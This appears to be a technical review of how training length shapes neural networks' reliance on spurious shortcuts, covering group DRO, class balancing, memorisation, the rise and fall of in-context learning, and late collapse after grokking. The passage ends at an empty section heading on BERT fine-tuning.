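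### Why the effect fades

The two-input model keeps the correction because it has no way to memorise. Puli and colleagues' noise experiment does provide one, with 298 noise inputs and about 100 minority examples out of 1,000. Adding a multiplier of 9 to that experiment would have these consequences:

1. At first the groups cancel, and the shortcut weight stays near zero. If the core input raises every margin by 1 unit, an example's own noise raises its margin by a further 1.5 units on average in the minority, but only 0.17 in the majority. The multiplier speeds up memorisation of the minority examples along with everything else.
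2. The minority margins therefore move ahead, and the minority losses shrink faster. The majority now has more influence on the shortcut weight, which begins to grow.
3. Eventually the model classifies every training example correctly, and all the losses approach zero. Nine times a tiny loss is still a tiny loss.
4. As the margins keep growing, the multiplier matters less and less. Under exponential loss, an example with margin *m* has loss e^(−*m*), and multiplying that by 9 is the same as reducing the margin by ln 9, or 2.2. This is a large change to a margin of 3 and a negligible one to a margin of 50.

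Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that if a linear model can classify every training example correctly, it reaches the same max-margin solution whatever the multipliers, provided they stay within fixed limits. The multipliers change only how quickly it gets there. If the model cannot separate the classes, the multipliers permanently affect which errors it makes.

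*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (2022) extends the result to very wide networks and to methods that adjust the multipliers during training, including group DRO. Deleting examples is different, as *Contextures* (2025) points out, because it changes which examples the model has to fit and therefore which solution training reaches.

These proofs describe the limit of indefinite training, which a linear model approaches only at a rate of 1/ln *t* after *t* steps. They do not show whether the correction will fade within a run of practical length.

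### Experiments with class weights

In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each. The class weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the share of test images that a network labelled as dogs depended strongly on these weights, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship.

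The networks also came to agree on individual images. For a typical test image, 82 per cent of the 17 weightings led to the same label, compared with 78 per cent of networks that differed only in their random starting point. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which removes some randomness. Even so, the multipliers seem to have mattered no more than chance differences between runs.

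The effect of the extra weight faded slowly, starting long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Its predictions took over 100 epochs to settle with the more extreme multipliers, whereas developers typically fine-tune BERT for three or four. A short fine-tuning run may therefore end while the extra weight still has a strong effect.

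A penalty on large network weights preserved part of the effect, presumably because it stops the margins from growing indefinitely. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, does not limit the margins and did not preserve the effect. Removing photographs of one class had a lasting influence on the predictions, and multipliers meant to offset the removal did not do so.

Vo (2025), in *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with three runs per setting. The differences between weightings disappeared by about epoch 230. The weight penalty again restored some of the effect when the classes were equal in size, but not when one class was rarer. On a simple set of points in a plane, though, multipliers were still correcting an imbalance after 10,000 epochs, so how long the effect lasts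 varies greatly between tasks.

### Group DRO and early stopping

Both of those studies weighted whole classes. Sagawa and colleagues tested the correction on shortcut groups, using group DRO. Group DRO keeps a multiplier for each group and raises it when the group's loss is high. But once a network fits every training example, every group's training loss is close to zero, so the network nearly minimises both the average loss and the worst group's loss.

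The experiments used Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a language dataset in which the task is to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The shortcut in MultiNLI is a negation word such as "never", which often accompanies a contradiction. The rarest group in CelebA is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 training examples. In MultiNLI it is implied sentences that contain a negation, with 1,521 of 206,175.

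The early-stopped runs lasted one epoch on the image datasets and three on MultiNLI. The runs to convergence lasted 300 epochs on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA and 20 on MultiNLI. Each cell gives training accuracy, then test accuracy, in per cent.

| Setting | Dataset | Average, standard training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
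| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 86.2 / 93.8 | 80.1 / 93.2 | 7.1 / 6.7 | 74.2 / 86.0 |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 91.3 / 94.6 | 87.5 / 91.8 | 14.2 / 25.0 | 85.1 / 88.3 |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 91.5 / 82.8 | 86.1 / 81.4 | 78.6 / 66.0 | 83.3 / 77.7 |
| Convergence | Waterbirds | 100.0 / 97.3 | 100.0 / 97.4 | 100.0 / 60.0 | 100.0 / 76.9 |
| Convergence | CelebA | 100.0 / 94.8 | 100.0 / 94.7 | 99.9 / 41.1 | 100.0 / 41.1 |
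| Convergence | MultiNLI | 99.9 / 82.5 | 99.3 / 82.0 | 99.9 / 65.7 | 99.0 / 66.4 |
| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 97.6 / 95.7 | 99.1 / 96.6 | 35.7 / 21.3 | 97.5 / 84.6 |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 95.7 / 95.8 | 95.0 / 93.5 | 40.4 / 37.8 | 93.4 / 86.7 |

With group DRO, longer training reduced worst-group test accuracy on all three datasets, by 9 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 11 on MultiNLI. Under standard training, the extra time raised this accuracy by 53 points on Waterbirds and 16 on CelebA, and barely changed it on MultiNLI.

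Worst-group accuracy moves in opposite directions under the two methods because the networks have learned different things by the end of the first epoch. By then, standard training on the two image datasets has fitted most of the training examples but still gets most of the worst group wrong. As further training fits those examples too, the network learns some things that also work on new images, so worst-group accuracy rises from a very low level.

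Group DRO makes the network reduce its loss on minority examples from the start, before it can memorise them. What the network learns at this stage works well on new images. Later, the network can memorise the minority examples, which removes their loss and with it the pressure against the shortcut. On CelebA, the two methods end with the same worst-group accuracy. On Waterbirds, group DRO is still 17 points ahead after 300 epochs, so the correction has weakened there but not vanished.

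The results with a strong weight penalty suggest that the number of epochs matters less than whether the network fits every training example. The penalty was 10,000 times its usual strength on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA. It prevented a perfect fit, and group DRO kept most of its advantage. Under standard training, the same penalty left worst-group accuracy at 21.3 per cent on Waterbirds. A network that cannot fit every example does poorly on minority examples unless something else in the training prevents this, so neither early stopping nor a penalty is enough on its own to stop reliance on shortcuts. On MultiNLI, stronger penalties did not help.

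Even with the penalty, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points for the smallest Waterbirds group, compared with 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term to each group's loss, proportional to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of examples in the group. This term keeps the multipliers high for small groups even when their training loss is low. The change raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent on Waterbirds and from 86.7 to 87.8 per cent on CelebA.

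Fixed multipliers can also work if training stops at the right time. When the researchers used group labels to choose the penalty and the stopping point, sampling every group equally often gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0 per cent on Waterbirds and 83.3 per cent on CelebA. Standard training with the same choices gave 63.7 and 47.8 per cent. On MultiNLI, equal sampling was slightly worse than standard training because it overemphasised the rarest group.

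### The collapse under class-balancing

Developers often have no group labels, so they balance the classes instead. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of doing this while fine-tuning pretrained networks. Subsetting deletes examples from the larger class until the classes are equal in size. Class upsampling draws examples of the smaller class more often, and class upweighting gives their loss more weight.

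On CelebA and CivilComments, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training under both upsampling and upweighting, and ended no higher than with no balancing. These are the datasets with the most unequal classes, at 5.7 to 1 and 7.9 to 1. The researchers did not use early stopping, and trained on CelebA for about three times as many steps as usual.

They attribute the collapse to overfitting on the minority group within the smaller class (blond men, in CelebA). With upsampling, each blond man appears about 67 times in 20 epochs and each non-blond person about 12 times, if an epoch draws as many examples as the training set contains. Balancing the classes also does not remove the shortcut. Gender still predicts hair colour well, because about 65 per cent of the women in a balanced batch are blond but only 11 per cent of the men.

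Subsetting avoids the extra repetition, but its effect depends on which examples it deletes. On CelebA, it keeps all the blond men and more than triples their share of the data. On Waterbirds, the larger class, landbirds, includes a minority group of 184 landbirds on water. Subsetting reduces that group to about 56, and worst-group accuracy falls.

LaBonte and colleagues' remedy, *mixture balancing*, combines subsetting and upsampling. It deletes part of the larger class, for example until the ratio is 3 to 1, and then upsamples the smaller class to make up the difference. With a 3 to 1 mixture on CivilComments, the network trains on each example of the smaller class three times as often as one of the larger class, instead of almost eight times. This gave the best worst-group accuracy on that dataset, 77.6 per cent. On Waterbirds, a 2 to 1 mixture was best, with 81.1 per cent against 79.9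 per cent for upsampling. On CelebA, mixture balancing made the collapse much milder, but subsetting was still better, at 74.1 per cent.

Stopping training early also appeared to limit the collapse, but the right stopping point is hard to find without group labels. Average accuracy can stay high while the worst group's accuracy falls.

### Greater shortcut use or memorised exceptions

A fall in worst-group accuracy could mean that the network relies more on the shortcut, or that it has replaced useful features with memorised exceptions. On CelebA, the network may instead be labelling fewer people as blond because the class correction has faded. Accuracy would then fall for blond women as well as blond men, even if the network used gender no more than before.

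Comparing training and test accuracy helps to separate these explanations. Between the early-stopped and converged group DRO runs on CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 85.1 to 100.0 per cent on the training images but fell from 88.3 to 41.1 per cent on new ones. If the network had only come to rely more on gender, it would also have made more mistakes on the blond men in the training set, so memorisation must be part of the explanation. But reliance on gender could still have grown without lowering training accuracy, because a network can classify a memorised example correctly whatever rule it applies to new ones.

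A more direct test for memorisation is to remove an example from the training set and measure how much the model's confidence in that example's label drops. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, estimated this drop on Waterbirds and found it was larger for minority examples than for majority ones. They then increased the loss on examples that a separate model got wrong when it had not trained on them. This reduced the drop and made it similar across groups. Worst-group accuracy was 88.1 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent for standard training.

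Experiments on individual neurons suggest that the memorisation itself does harm. *FairDropout* (2025) reports an experiment on CelebA in which researchers identified the neurons most responsible for the network's answer on each minority training example and switched them off. Worst-group accuracy on new images improved in about 75 per cent of cases. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) also traces the memorised minority examples to a small share of a network's neurons.

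To test whether reliance on the shortcut also grows, researchers would have to change the shortcut in new images, for instance by swapping the background behind each bird, and count how many of the model's answers change at each checkpoint. If that count stays level while worst-group accuracy falls, the model has not come to rely more on the shortcut. Sagawa et al. and LaBonte et al. tracked accuracy by group instead, so their results are good evidence that long training undoes the correction, but not that it increases reliance on the shortcut.

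## How a general strategy can be replaced by memorised answers

In the group DRO runs, accuracy on new minority examples fell as the network memorised those in its training set. Memorisation can also replace a strategy that already gives the right answer on every training example. The model then loses an ability to generalise, even though its training data have not changed and its training loss is still falling.

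Researchers have studied this most closely for *in-context learning*, in which a model works out an answer from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. The alternative is *in-weights learning*, in which the model recalls answers stored in its weights during training.

Suppose that character A has the label 24 throughout training and character B has the label 25. If a prompt lists A with 24 and B with 25 and then asks for A's label, a model can answer 24 either by reading the prompt or by recalling the pair from training. But if the prompt lists A with 1 and B with 0, only a model that reads the prompt can answer 1, because the memorised label for A is still 24.

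### In-context learning that disappears

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 images of each. Every training sequence contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled query image. Three of the eight showed the same character as the query, and three showed one other character. Each character kept its label throughout training, so a model could label the query either by copying the label from the matching images or by memorising which label belonged to each character.

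The researchers tested the two strategies separately. For in-context learning, they randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to two characters in each prompt, so guessing would score 50 per cent. For in-weights learning, they kept the trained labels but left the query's character out of the prompt, so guessing would be right about once in 1,600 tries.

Earlier experiments with this task had stopped after 500,000 steps, before in-context accuracy reached its peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of theirs for up to 50 million steps. In-context accuracy peaked and then faded away, while in-weights accuracy slowly rose. The networks were already classifying every training sequence correctly, and the training loss kept falling as their predictions became more confident, so the change could not be seen from the loss alone.

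Several changes to the data or the network affected the decline:

| Change | Effect on in-context learning |
|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect |
| Wider network | Higher peak, slower decline |
| More images of each character | Higher peak at first, but faster decline |
| More characters | Higher peak, slower decline |
| Some characters moderately more common than others | Later peak, slower decline |
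| A few characters far more common than the rest | Never appears |
| Moderate penalty on squared weights (L2 regularisation) | No decline within the run |

The number of characters matters more than the number of examples. In-context learning peaked higher and lasted longer on a set of 12,800 characters with 20 images each than on an equally large set of 1,600 characters with 160 images each. This may be because each character came up less often in the first set, which slowed memorisation.

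With the weight penalty, in-weights accuracy rose and then fell, instead of in-context accuracy. A stronger penalty made in-context learning fade again, without any in-weights learning to replace it. The penalty helped when Singh and colleagues applied it to the layers that process the images or to the feed-forward layers, where earlier work had located stored facts, but not when they applied it only to the attention layers. This suggests that in-context learning fades because in-weights learning displaces it.

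### How the strategies help and then displace each other

A follow-up study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the effect in a network small enough to examine in detail. The network had two attention layers, and the study used 12,800 characters and only two labelled images per prompt.

The researchers found that the final strategy still depended on the prompt. The network used its weights to recall which of the labels in the prompt belonged to the query, which they call *context-constrained in-weights learning*. It did little better than chance when the correct label was missing from the prompt, but chose that label 98.7 per cent of the time when it was present and attached to the wrong character.

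They also ran a conflict test, in which they swapped two trained labels. If the network was trained to label A as 24 and B as 25, the test prompt showed A with 25 and B with 24. When asked about A, a network that uses the prompt answers 25, and one that uses the stored label answers 24. The share of answers that matched the prompt peaked early and later fell to zero. Both strategies were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences. By 20 million, each character had been the query roughly 1,560 times. The fall to zero, rather than to about 50 per cent, is direct evidence that the network came to rely more on stored labels, which the group DRO results could not provide.

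The two strategies use the same second layer but need different things from the first:

1. For in-context learning, the first layer copies information about each image to the label that follows it. The second layer then finds the label whose image matches the query and copies it to the output.
2. For context-constrained recall, the first layer stops copying from the images, and each label position processes only its own label. The second layer finds the label that the network has learned to associate with the query and copies that one.

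To check this, the researchers put the second layer from the end of training into earlier checkpoints. This barely changed the networks' behaviour, except at the very start of training. When the researchers instead fixed the first layer at its state in one checkpoint, the network's behaviour stopped changing from that point on.

The shared layer also helps explain why in-context learning appears. When the researchers reassigned the labels in every prompt, so that only in-context learning could work, a new network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly if they gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. A network that had already fully learned context-constrained recall did not develop in-context learning, even when they moved it to data that allowed both. The slower strategy therefore helps build a part that in-context learning needs, then displaces in-context learning by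 taking over the first layer.

A simple mathematical model shows why the displacement can happen so late. The loss is (*E*₁ + μ) × *E*₂ plus a penalty for using both strategies at once, where *E*₁ is the error of in-context learning and *E*₂ is the error of recall. If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the loss to zero, so the one that develops faster persists. If μ is 0.1, perfect in-context learning still leaves a loss of 0.1 × *E*₂, so training continues to improve recall, and the penalty eventually removes in-context learning.

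In the real task, μ could represent imprecise matching, since the network has to match the query to a different drawing of the same character. Singh and colleagues tested this by putting the query image itself in the prompt. In-context learning then persisted in both the small network and a 12-layer network like the 2023 networks.

### When recall becomes the better strategy

Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, explain when memorised answers replace the general strategy by comparing how well each would do on new data. They assume the model uses whichever has the lower expected error for a given input. If the model has seen that input *N* times and there are *C* possible labels, the avoidable part of the loss from memorised answers (the in-weights loss) is at most about ((*C* − 1)/2) × ln *N*/*N*, which shrinks towards zero as *N*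 grows. The loss from the general strategy (the in-context loss) does not shrink towards zero, because attention always gives some weight to irrelevant examples in the prompt.

In one of the paper's settings, the prompt has eight examples and there are ten possible labels. The in-context loss cannot fall below 0.028 if one of the examples is irrelevant, or 0.127 if four are. If the labels contain no noise, the in-weights loss falls below the first limit after the model has seen the same input about 1,100 times, and below the second after about 185 times. These numbers depend on how sharply attention can focus, but the model should switch to recall sooner for common inputs than for rare ones.

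Experiments with small transformers matched the theory. In-context learning faded first for common classes and lasted longer when there was a larger number of rare classes. It did not fade when the inputs were noisy enough to make recall unreliable. The theory does not explain why recall replaces in-context learning when both can reach the same accuracy. The account based on imprecise matching offers a reason, which is that one strategy can be more confident than another that is equally accurate.

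Recall is also less useful when the answers change during training. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025) varied how often the labels of Omniglot characters changed and how often the prompt gave the right label. Stable labels favoured in-weights learning, while changing labels with reliable prompts favoured in-context learning.

Networks can also switch from memorised answers to a general strategy. When the task was to predict points on a slowly changing sine curve, they first used a stored approximation and only later learned to infer the curve from the prompt. Ku and colleagues argue that networks start with the strategy that is easier to learn and later adopt the one that works better in the long run. To test this, they made memorising easier by cutting the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100. The networks then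 started with in-weights learning, which relies on memorised answers, and moved to in-context learning, which uses the prompt.

When prompts were always right, in-context learning persisted even though the labels never changed. This seems to contradict the 2023 result, but Ku and colleagues' runs may have been too short to show the decline. They trained for only 50,000 steps, while in-context accuracy in the 2023 experiments had not yet peaked after 500,000.

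### The same pattern in BERT

Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024), in *Dual Process Learning*, looked for a similar change in BERT, an early language model trained to fill in missing words. They used the MultiBERTs, a set of BERT models with checkpoints saved throughout pretraining.

A reader can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective in "the gluck is wug" without having seen either word before. Anand and colleagues call the equivalent ability in a model *structural in-context learning*. This ability has to work even when a token's *embedding*, the list of numbers the model uses to represent it, carries no learned information.

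At each checkpoint in a language model's pretraining, researchers trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal representations, to tell nouns from adjectives in ordinary sentences. They then tested it on sentences like "The dog is happy", with random embeddings in place of the noun and the adjective. The accuracy of the probe on the model's seventh layer rose sharply early in pretraining but fell to chance by the end. When the noun and adjective were swapped, as in "The happy is dog", the probe's answers depended more on the word and less on its position as pretraining continued.

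These results are less direct than those from Omniglot. A probe trained on ordinary words might learn to use each word's identity and miss information about position that the model still computes. A model that loses structural in-context learning may also still use its prompt. In an artificial version of the task, small models failed completely on random embeddings but often still used context for tokens seen in training. They lost both abilities only when a few tokens were extremely common and the rest very rare.

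The L2 penalty that preserved in-context learning in 2023 experiments did not preserve structural in-context learning, but *active forgetting* did. This method resets all embeddings at regular intervals, here every 1,000 steps, so the model cannot depend on what they store. Because the resets also stop the model from memorising useful facts about common words, Anand and colleagues tried *temporary forgetting*, which ends the resets after the early part of training. With suitable settings, small models then recalled the class of common tokens and used context for rare or new ones. The researchers have not tested the method in large-scale pretraining.

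### Late collapse after grokking

A network can also lose the ability it gained through grokking. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) trained a three-layer network without weight decay on 1,000 images of handwritten digits for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the data. Test accuracy peaked at around 1 million steps and had dropped to about 50 per cent by 10 million, while training accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. In a run with a small amount of weight decay, test accuracy slipped slightly and then stayed near its peak.

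Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, added a second task, in which a small transformer adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Average test accuracy fell from 97 to 68 per cent. They describe the collapse on both tasks as a return to chance, but guessing would score only 10 per cent on the digits and less than 1 per cent on the additions, so the networks had lost much but not all of their ability to generalise.

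The proposed warning signal needs no test data. It is found by shuffling the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and then calculating the eigenvalues of the shuffled matrix multiplied by its transpose. These eigenvalues measure how strongly the shuffled matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Random-matrix theory predicts the range they should fall in, and an eigenvalue far above that range is called a *correlation trap*. A few weights of extremely large magnitude can cause one. In the digit network, one first-layer weight had reached about −14.8 after the collapse, while most were still near zero.

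The traps appeared at around the time of the collapse on both tasks, but they do not predict it precisely. In the 2026 results, the digit network had no traps at peak accuracy and an average of 7.5 in its first layer after the collapse. In the 2025 results for what appears to be the same experiment, each layer already had one trap at peak accuracy. Traps also appeared in the run with weight decay, where accuracy barely fell.

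Prakash and Martin's other indicator, α, describes how quickly the large eigenvalues of the unshuffled matrix become rarer as their size increases. They expect a value near 2 in a well-trained layer and treat lower values as a sign of overfitting. After the collapse, the average α was 1.1 in the digit network but 3.9 in the addition network, so it moved in opposite directions on the two tasks.

Both papers track the collapse only in small networks. Prakash and Martin also report that many layers in OpenAI's language models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b have α below 2. They measured only the weights, so their results do not show that low α makes either model generalise worse.

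### Memorised answers as shortcuts

A memorised answer can be a shortcut or a core feature, depending on the task. If developers want a model to follow its prompt, memorised labels are a shortcut, because they are correct throughout training but wrong when a prompt reassigns them. The memorised answer is the core feature, and copying from the prompt the shortcut, if developers want the model to state facts correctly even when the prompt contains mistakes. The collapse after grokking is overfitting rather than shortcut learning, because it appears on an in-distribution test.

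### From small networks to large language models

The results from small networks do not imply that large language models will generally lose in-context learning. Ordinary text contains a very large number of different words, most of them rare, and both properties delayed the decline in the 2023 experiments. Singh and colleagues suggest that this may be why nobody had reported the decline in large models. They did not train large models, but they found the same rise and fall in small transformers when they replaced the images with word embeddings from the LLaMA language models.

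The closest evidence from a larger model comes from Chan and colleagues, who fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini Nano 1 on eight questions about where people live. Before fine-tuning, if the prompt gave a new city for one of these people, the model always answered with that city. Afterwards, it sometimes gave the memorised city instead. The test covered only those eight questions, so it does not show that the model became worse at using information in prompts about other subjects.

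Repetition is probably the most important difference. The small networks saw each character hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a language model may see an obscure fact only a few times in pretraining. If the theory carries over to language models, stored answers should override the prompt first for material repeated most often in training, and last for new or rare material.

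## When longer training weakens the shortcut

Longer training can also move a model from a shortcut to the core feature. This can happen because the loss stays high on the minority examples, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose the shortcut gives the right answer in 90 per cent of the training examples and a classifier relies on it alone. The classifier's average loss is lowest when it gives the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The loss is then 0.11 on each majority example and 2.30 on each minority example, so the minority accounts for 71 per cent of the total loss but a tenth of the data.

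Raising or lowering the shortcut's weight would now increase the total loss. To reduce the loss further, the classifier has to memorise the exceptions or learn the core feature. Learning the core feature lowers the loss on every example at once, while memorising lowers it on one exception at a time. If memorising is hard enough, gradient descent should learn the core feature, and further training should weaken the classifier's reliance on the shortcut.

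### A second phase in small transformers

The clearest example comes from Chou and Hoang, who trained transformers to judge whether the sum of five numbers is odd or even, with the largest number as the shortcut. They trained each type of transformer 30 times from different random starts, for 15,000 epochs on 16,384 examples. The types differed in their number of layers and of attention heads, the parts of a layer that select which inputs to combine. The table shows how many of the 30 runs answered every question in the conflict test correctly at some point.

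| Network | Shortcut right 50% of the time | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 0 | 13 | 23 |

In the first column, the largest number gives no information about the answer, so there is no shortcut to learn.

When the shortcut was right 90 per cent of the time, all four types of network followed it at first. Their accuracy was soon almost perfect where the shortcut worked and close to zero on the conflict test. Nearly all the single-layer networks stayed that way for the whole run. In 39 of the 60 two-layer runs, conflict accuracy later rose to 100 per cent while accuracy on the other examples stayed near 99 per cent. The rise began after a few hundred epochs in some runs and after more than 10,000 in others, so a shorter experiment would have missed some of these rises.

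Memorised exceptions cannot explain the result, because the conflict test used new examples. The networks' attention also moved away from the largest number. On a sample input at the end of training, that number received 22 per cent of the attention in the successful runs of the two-layer, two-head network, compared with 62 per cent in the unsuccessful runs.

Some networks recovered only temporarily. One single-layer network reached 99.95 per cent on the conflict test near epoch 2,400, then fell back to 3 per cent. Some two-layer networks also regressed after a perfect score. The table therefore shows how many networks ever found the core rule, including those that later lost it.

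### Why a stronger imbalance can help

In the two-layer networks, a stronger shortcut made success more likely. Chou and Hoang attribute this to *shortcut saturation*. Once the shortcut fits the majority of examples almost perfectly, their gradients nearly vanish, while the gradients from the conflicting minority stay large. In the two-layer, two-head networks trained with a 90 per cent shortcut, the average gradient from conflict examples was 16.8 times that from the other examples at the end of training. With balanced data, the two were about equal.

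A large ratio cannot be enough on its own. Training stops changing the network when the two groups' total gradients cancel. With nine majority examples for each minority example, this happens when the average minority gradient is nine times as large as the average majority gradient and points in the opposite direction. The single-layer, single-head networks ended almost exactly there, with a ratio of 8.8 and nearly opposite gradients, so their large ratio was a sign that training was stuck. In the successful two-layer runs, the two gradients had largely stopped opposing each other. The ratio of 16.8 was also measured at the end of training, when most of the runs had already recovered, so it may be partly a result of the recovery.

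Another possible explanation is that the network learns something from the shortcut that it can reuse. The largest number is one of the five in the sum, and to use it the network must represent whether a number is odd or even, which the core rule also requires. When the shortcut was strongest in the two-layer, two-head networks, their encoding of odd and even scored 0.80 out of a possible 0.87, compared with 0.29 for networks trained on balanced data. Chou and Hoang's results do not settle which explanation is right, because they switched off individual attention heads to see what each contributed but did not change the gradients or the encoding during training to see whether recovery depended on them.

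Both explanations fit the results of a second task, in which the network had to give the sum's remainder after division by 3 and the shortcut was to give the first number's remainder. No two-layer network succeeded when the shortcut was right a third of the time, which is chance. Of the 30 two-layer, two-head networks, 27 succeeded when it was right half the time, and 28 succeeded when it was right only 15 per cent of the time. In the 15 per cent case, the first number's remainder still carries information about the answer because it matches less often than chance.

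Imbalance is not always necessary, however. When the researchers made the odd-or-even task easier by using numbers from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 19, all ten two-layer, two-head networks learned the core rule from balanced data.

### How this differs from grokking

The late recovery resembles grokking, in which generalisation also comes late. According to *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026), the prominent explanation for the delay is that the network at first behaves like a linear model and is slow to start learning new features.

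*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a simple model with one core feature and many nuisance inputs. The delay between fitting the training data and generalising depends on the initial weights, the strength of the core signal, the regularisation and the number of training examples relative to the number of inputs. This delayed generalisation, known as grokking, can occur without weight decay. Even when the core feature's weight is close to its ideal value, the weights fitted to the nuisance inputs can keep test accuracy low.

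In ordinary grokking, the delayed improvement shows up on an in-distribution test. In Chou and Hoang's task, a network that follows a 90 per cent shortcut already scores about 90 per cent on such a test, so most of the later improvement is visible only on the conflict test.

### The shortcut stays in the network

A model can recover from shortcut learning and still retain the shortcut. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) trained networks with 100 hidden units on lists of values, each +1 or −1. The core rule was to multiply ten of the values together, and the shortcut was to multiply four others. Training used fresh examples throughout, so memorising them could not help.

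When the shortcut matched the label in 90 per cent of training examples, the networks learned the shortcut first and the core rule later, using largely separate groups of hidden units. To test whether the shortcut remained, the researchers retrained only the last layer to predict it. The retrained layer predicted the shortcut well even after the networks had learned the core rule. The original last-layer weights on the shortcut units had also stayed high, and regularisation did not remove them. The shortcut faded only when the correlation was weak, at around 60 per cent.

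The loss function helps explain why. Suppose the core feature adds *c* to every example's margin, while the shortcut adds *s* in the majority and subtracts *s* in the minority. If the shortcut holds in 90 per cent of examples, the value of *s* that minimises the logistic loss is 2.20 when *c* is zero and 1.28 when *c* is 2, and it stays above 1.10 however large *c* becomes. The network classifies minority examples correctly once *c* exceeds *s*, but using the shortcut still lowers the loss. The shortcut's share of the output falls as *c* grows, as in the slow 1/ln *t* decline of the linear model.

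Retraining the last layer on balanced data removes most of the remaining reliance on the shortcut. It cut the average weight on the shortcut units from 0.97 to 0.01, while the weight on the core units fell only from 1.53 to 0.57. Larger image networks may not separate the two features as clearly. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) reports that no single layer is responsible for a shortcut. Earlier layers mostly encode the shortcut, and later ones lose information about the core feature.

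Qiu and colleagues also found that a stronger shortcut slows the learning of the core feature. Once the network has made the best possible use of a shortcut that is right a fraction λ of the time, the gradient for the core feature is 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the correlation. This factor is 0.36 when the shortcut is right 90 per cent of the time and 0.04 when it is right 99 per cent of the time.

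This seems to conflict with Chou and Hoang's result, in which a stronger shortcut helped. The inputs may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues' shortcut used different inputs from the core rule, so learning it gave the network nothing to reuse, whereas Chou and Hoang's shortcut used one of the numbers in the sum.

### Random batches and large steps

How a network trains can matter as much as how long it trains. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* models the competition between the core feature and the shortcut as a game in which each training example is a player. A player's strategy is whether its gradient mainly trains a part of the network that detects the core feature or a part that detects the shortcut, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. In each round, players tend to move to the strategy that has been giving the higher payoff, and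 a few switch at random.

The paper proves that all the players eventually choose the shortcut if every step uses the whole training set, but the core feature if each step uses a small random batch. A few players who choose the core feature are always outnumbered in the whole set and gain little from each step. With small batches, several of them can land in the same batch by chance, gain more than the shortcut players and start to spread.

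The proofs assume that the two parts of the network already exist and that training continues indefinitely. The result for whole-set training cannot hold for all models, because the two-input model is also trained on the whole set at each step, and its core weight soon overtakes its shortcut weight.

The paper's experiments used digits in two classes, with 90 per cent of one class coloured red and 90 per cent of the other green. Colour accounted for 25 per cent of the variation between images and the digit's class for 17 per cent, which fits the finding that the network learned colour first. Smaller batches reduced the network's reliance on colour, while adding random noise to the images preserved it. But smaller batches also mean more steps per epoch, which could itself favour the core feature.

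Higher learning rates also appear to reduce reliance on shortcuts. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained several types of image network at different learning rates, in most cases until they classified every training example correctly. Higher rates improved accuracy on test data without the shortcut correlation, up to the point where training became unstable. A larger transformer also had better worst-group accuracy on CelebA at higher rates.

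Their explanation is that large steps quickly make the network's outputs bigger, so it becomes very confident in the shortcut's answer. Suppose 2.5 per cent of the examples contradict the shortcut, as in two of their datasets. If the shortcut gives the examples that fit it a margin of 1 and those that contradict it a margin of −1, the contradicting examples account for about 10 per cent of the logistic loss. At margins of 5 and −5, they account for 95 per cent. These confident mistakes then dominate the next updates and push the network away from the shortcut. With small steps this effect is weaker, and the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the exceptions.

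Across learning rates, the networks whose loss was at some point most dominated by minority examples also tended to have the best test accuracy. This correlation supports the mechanism but does not prove it. In one comparison, a high-rate network followed for 3,500 steps relied more on the core feature than a low-rate network followed for 15,000, which shows that the benefit in these experiments did not come from training for more steps.

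### Longer fine-tuning of BERT

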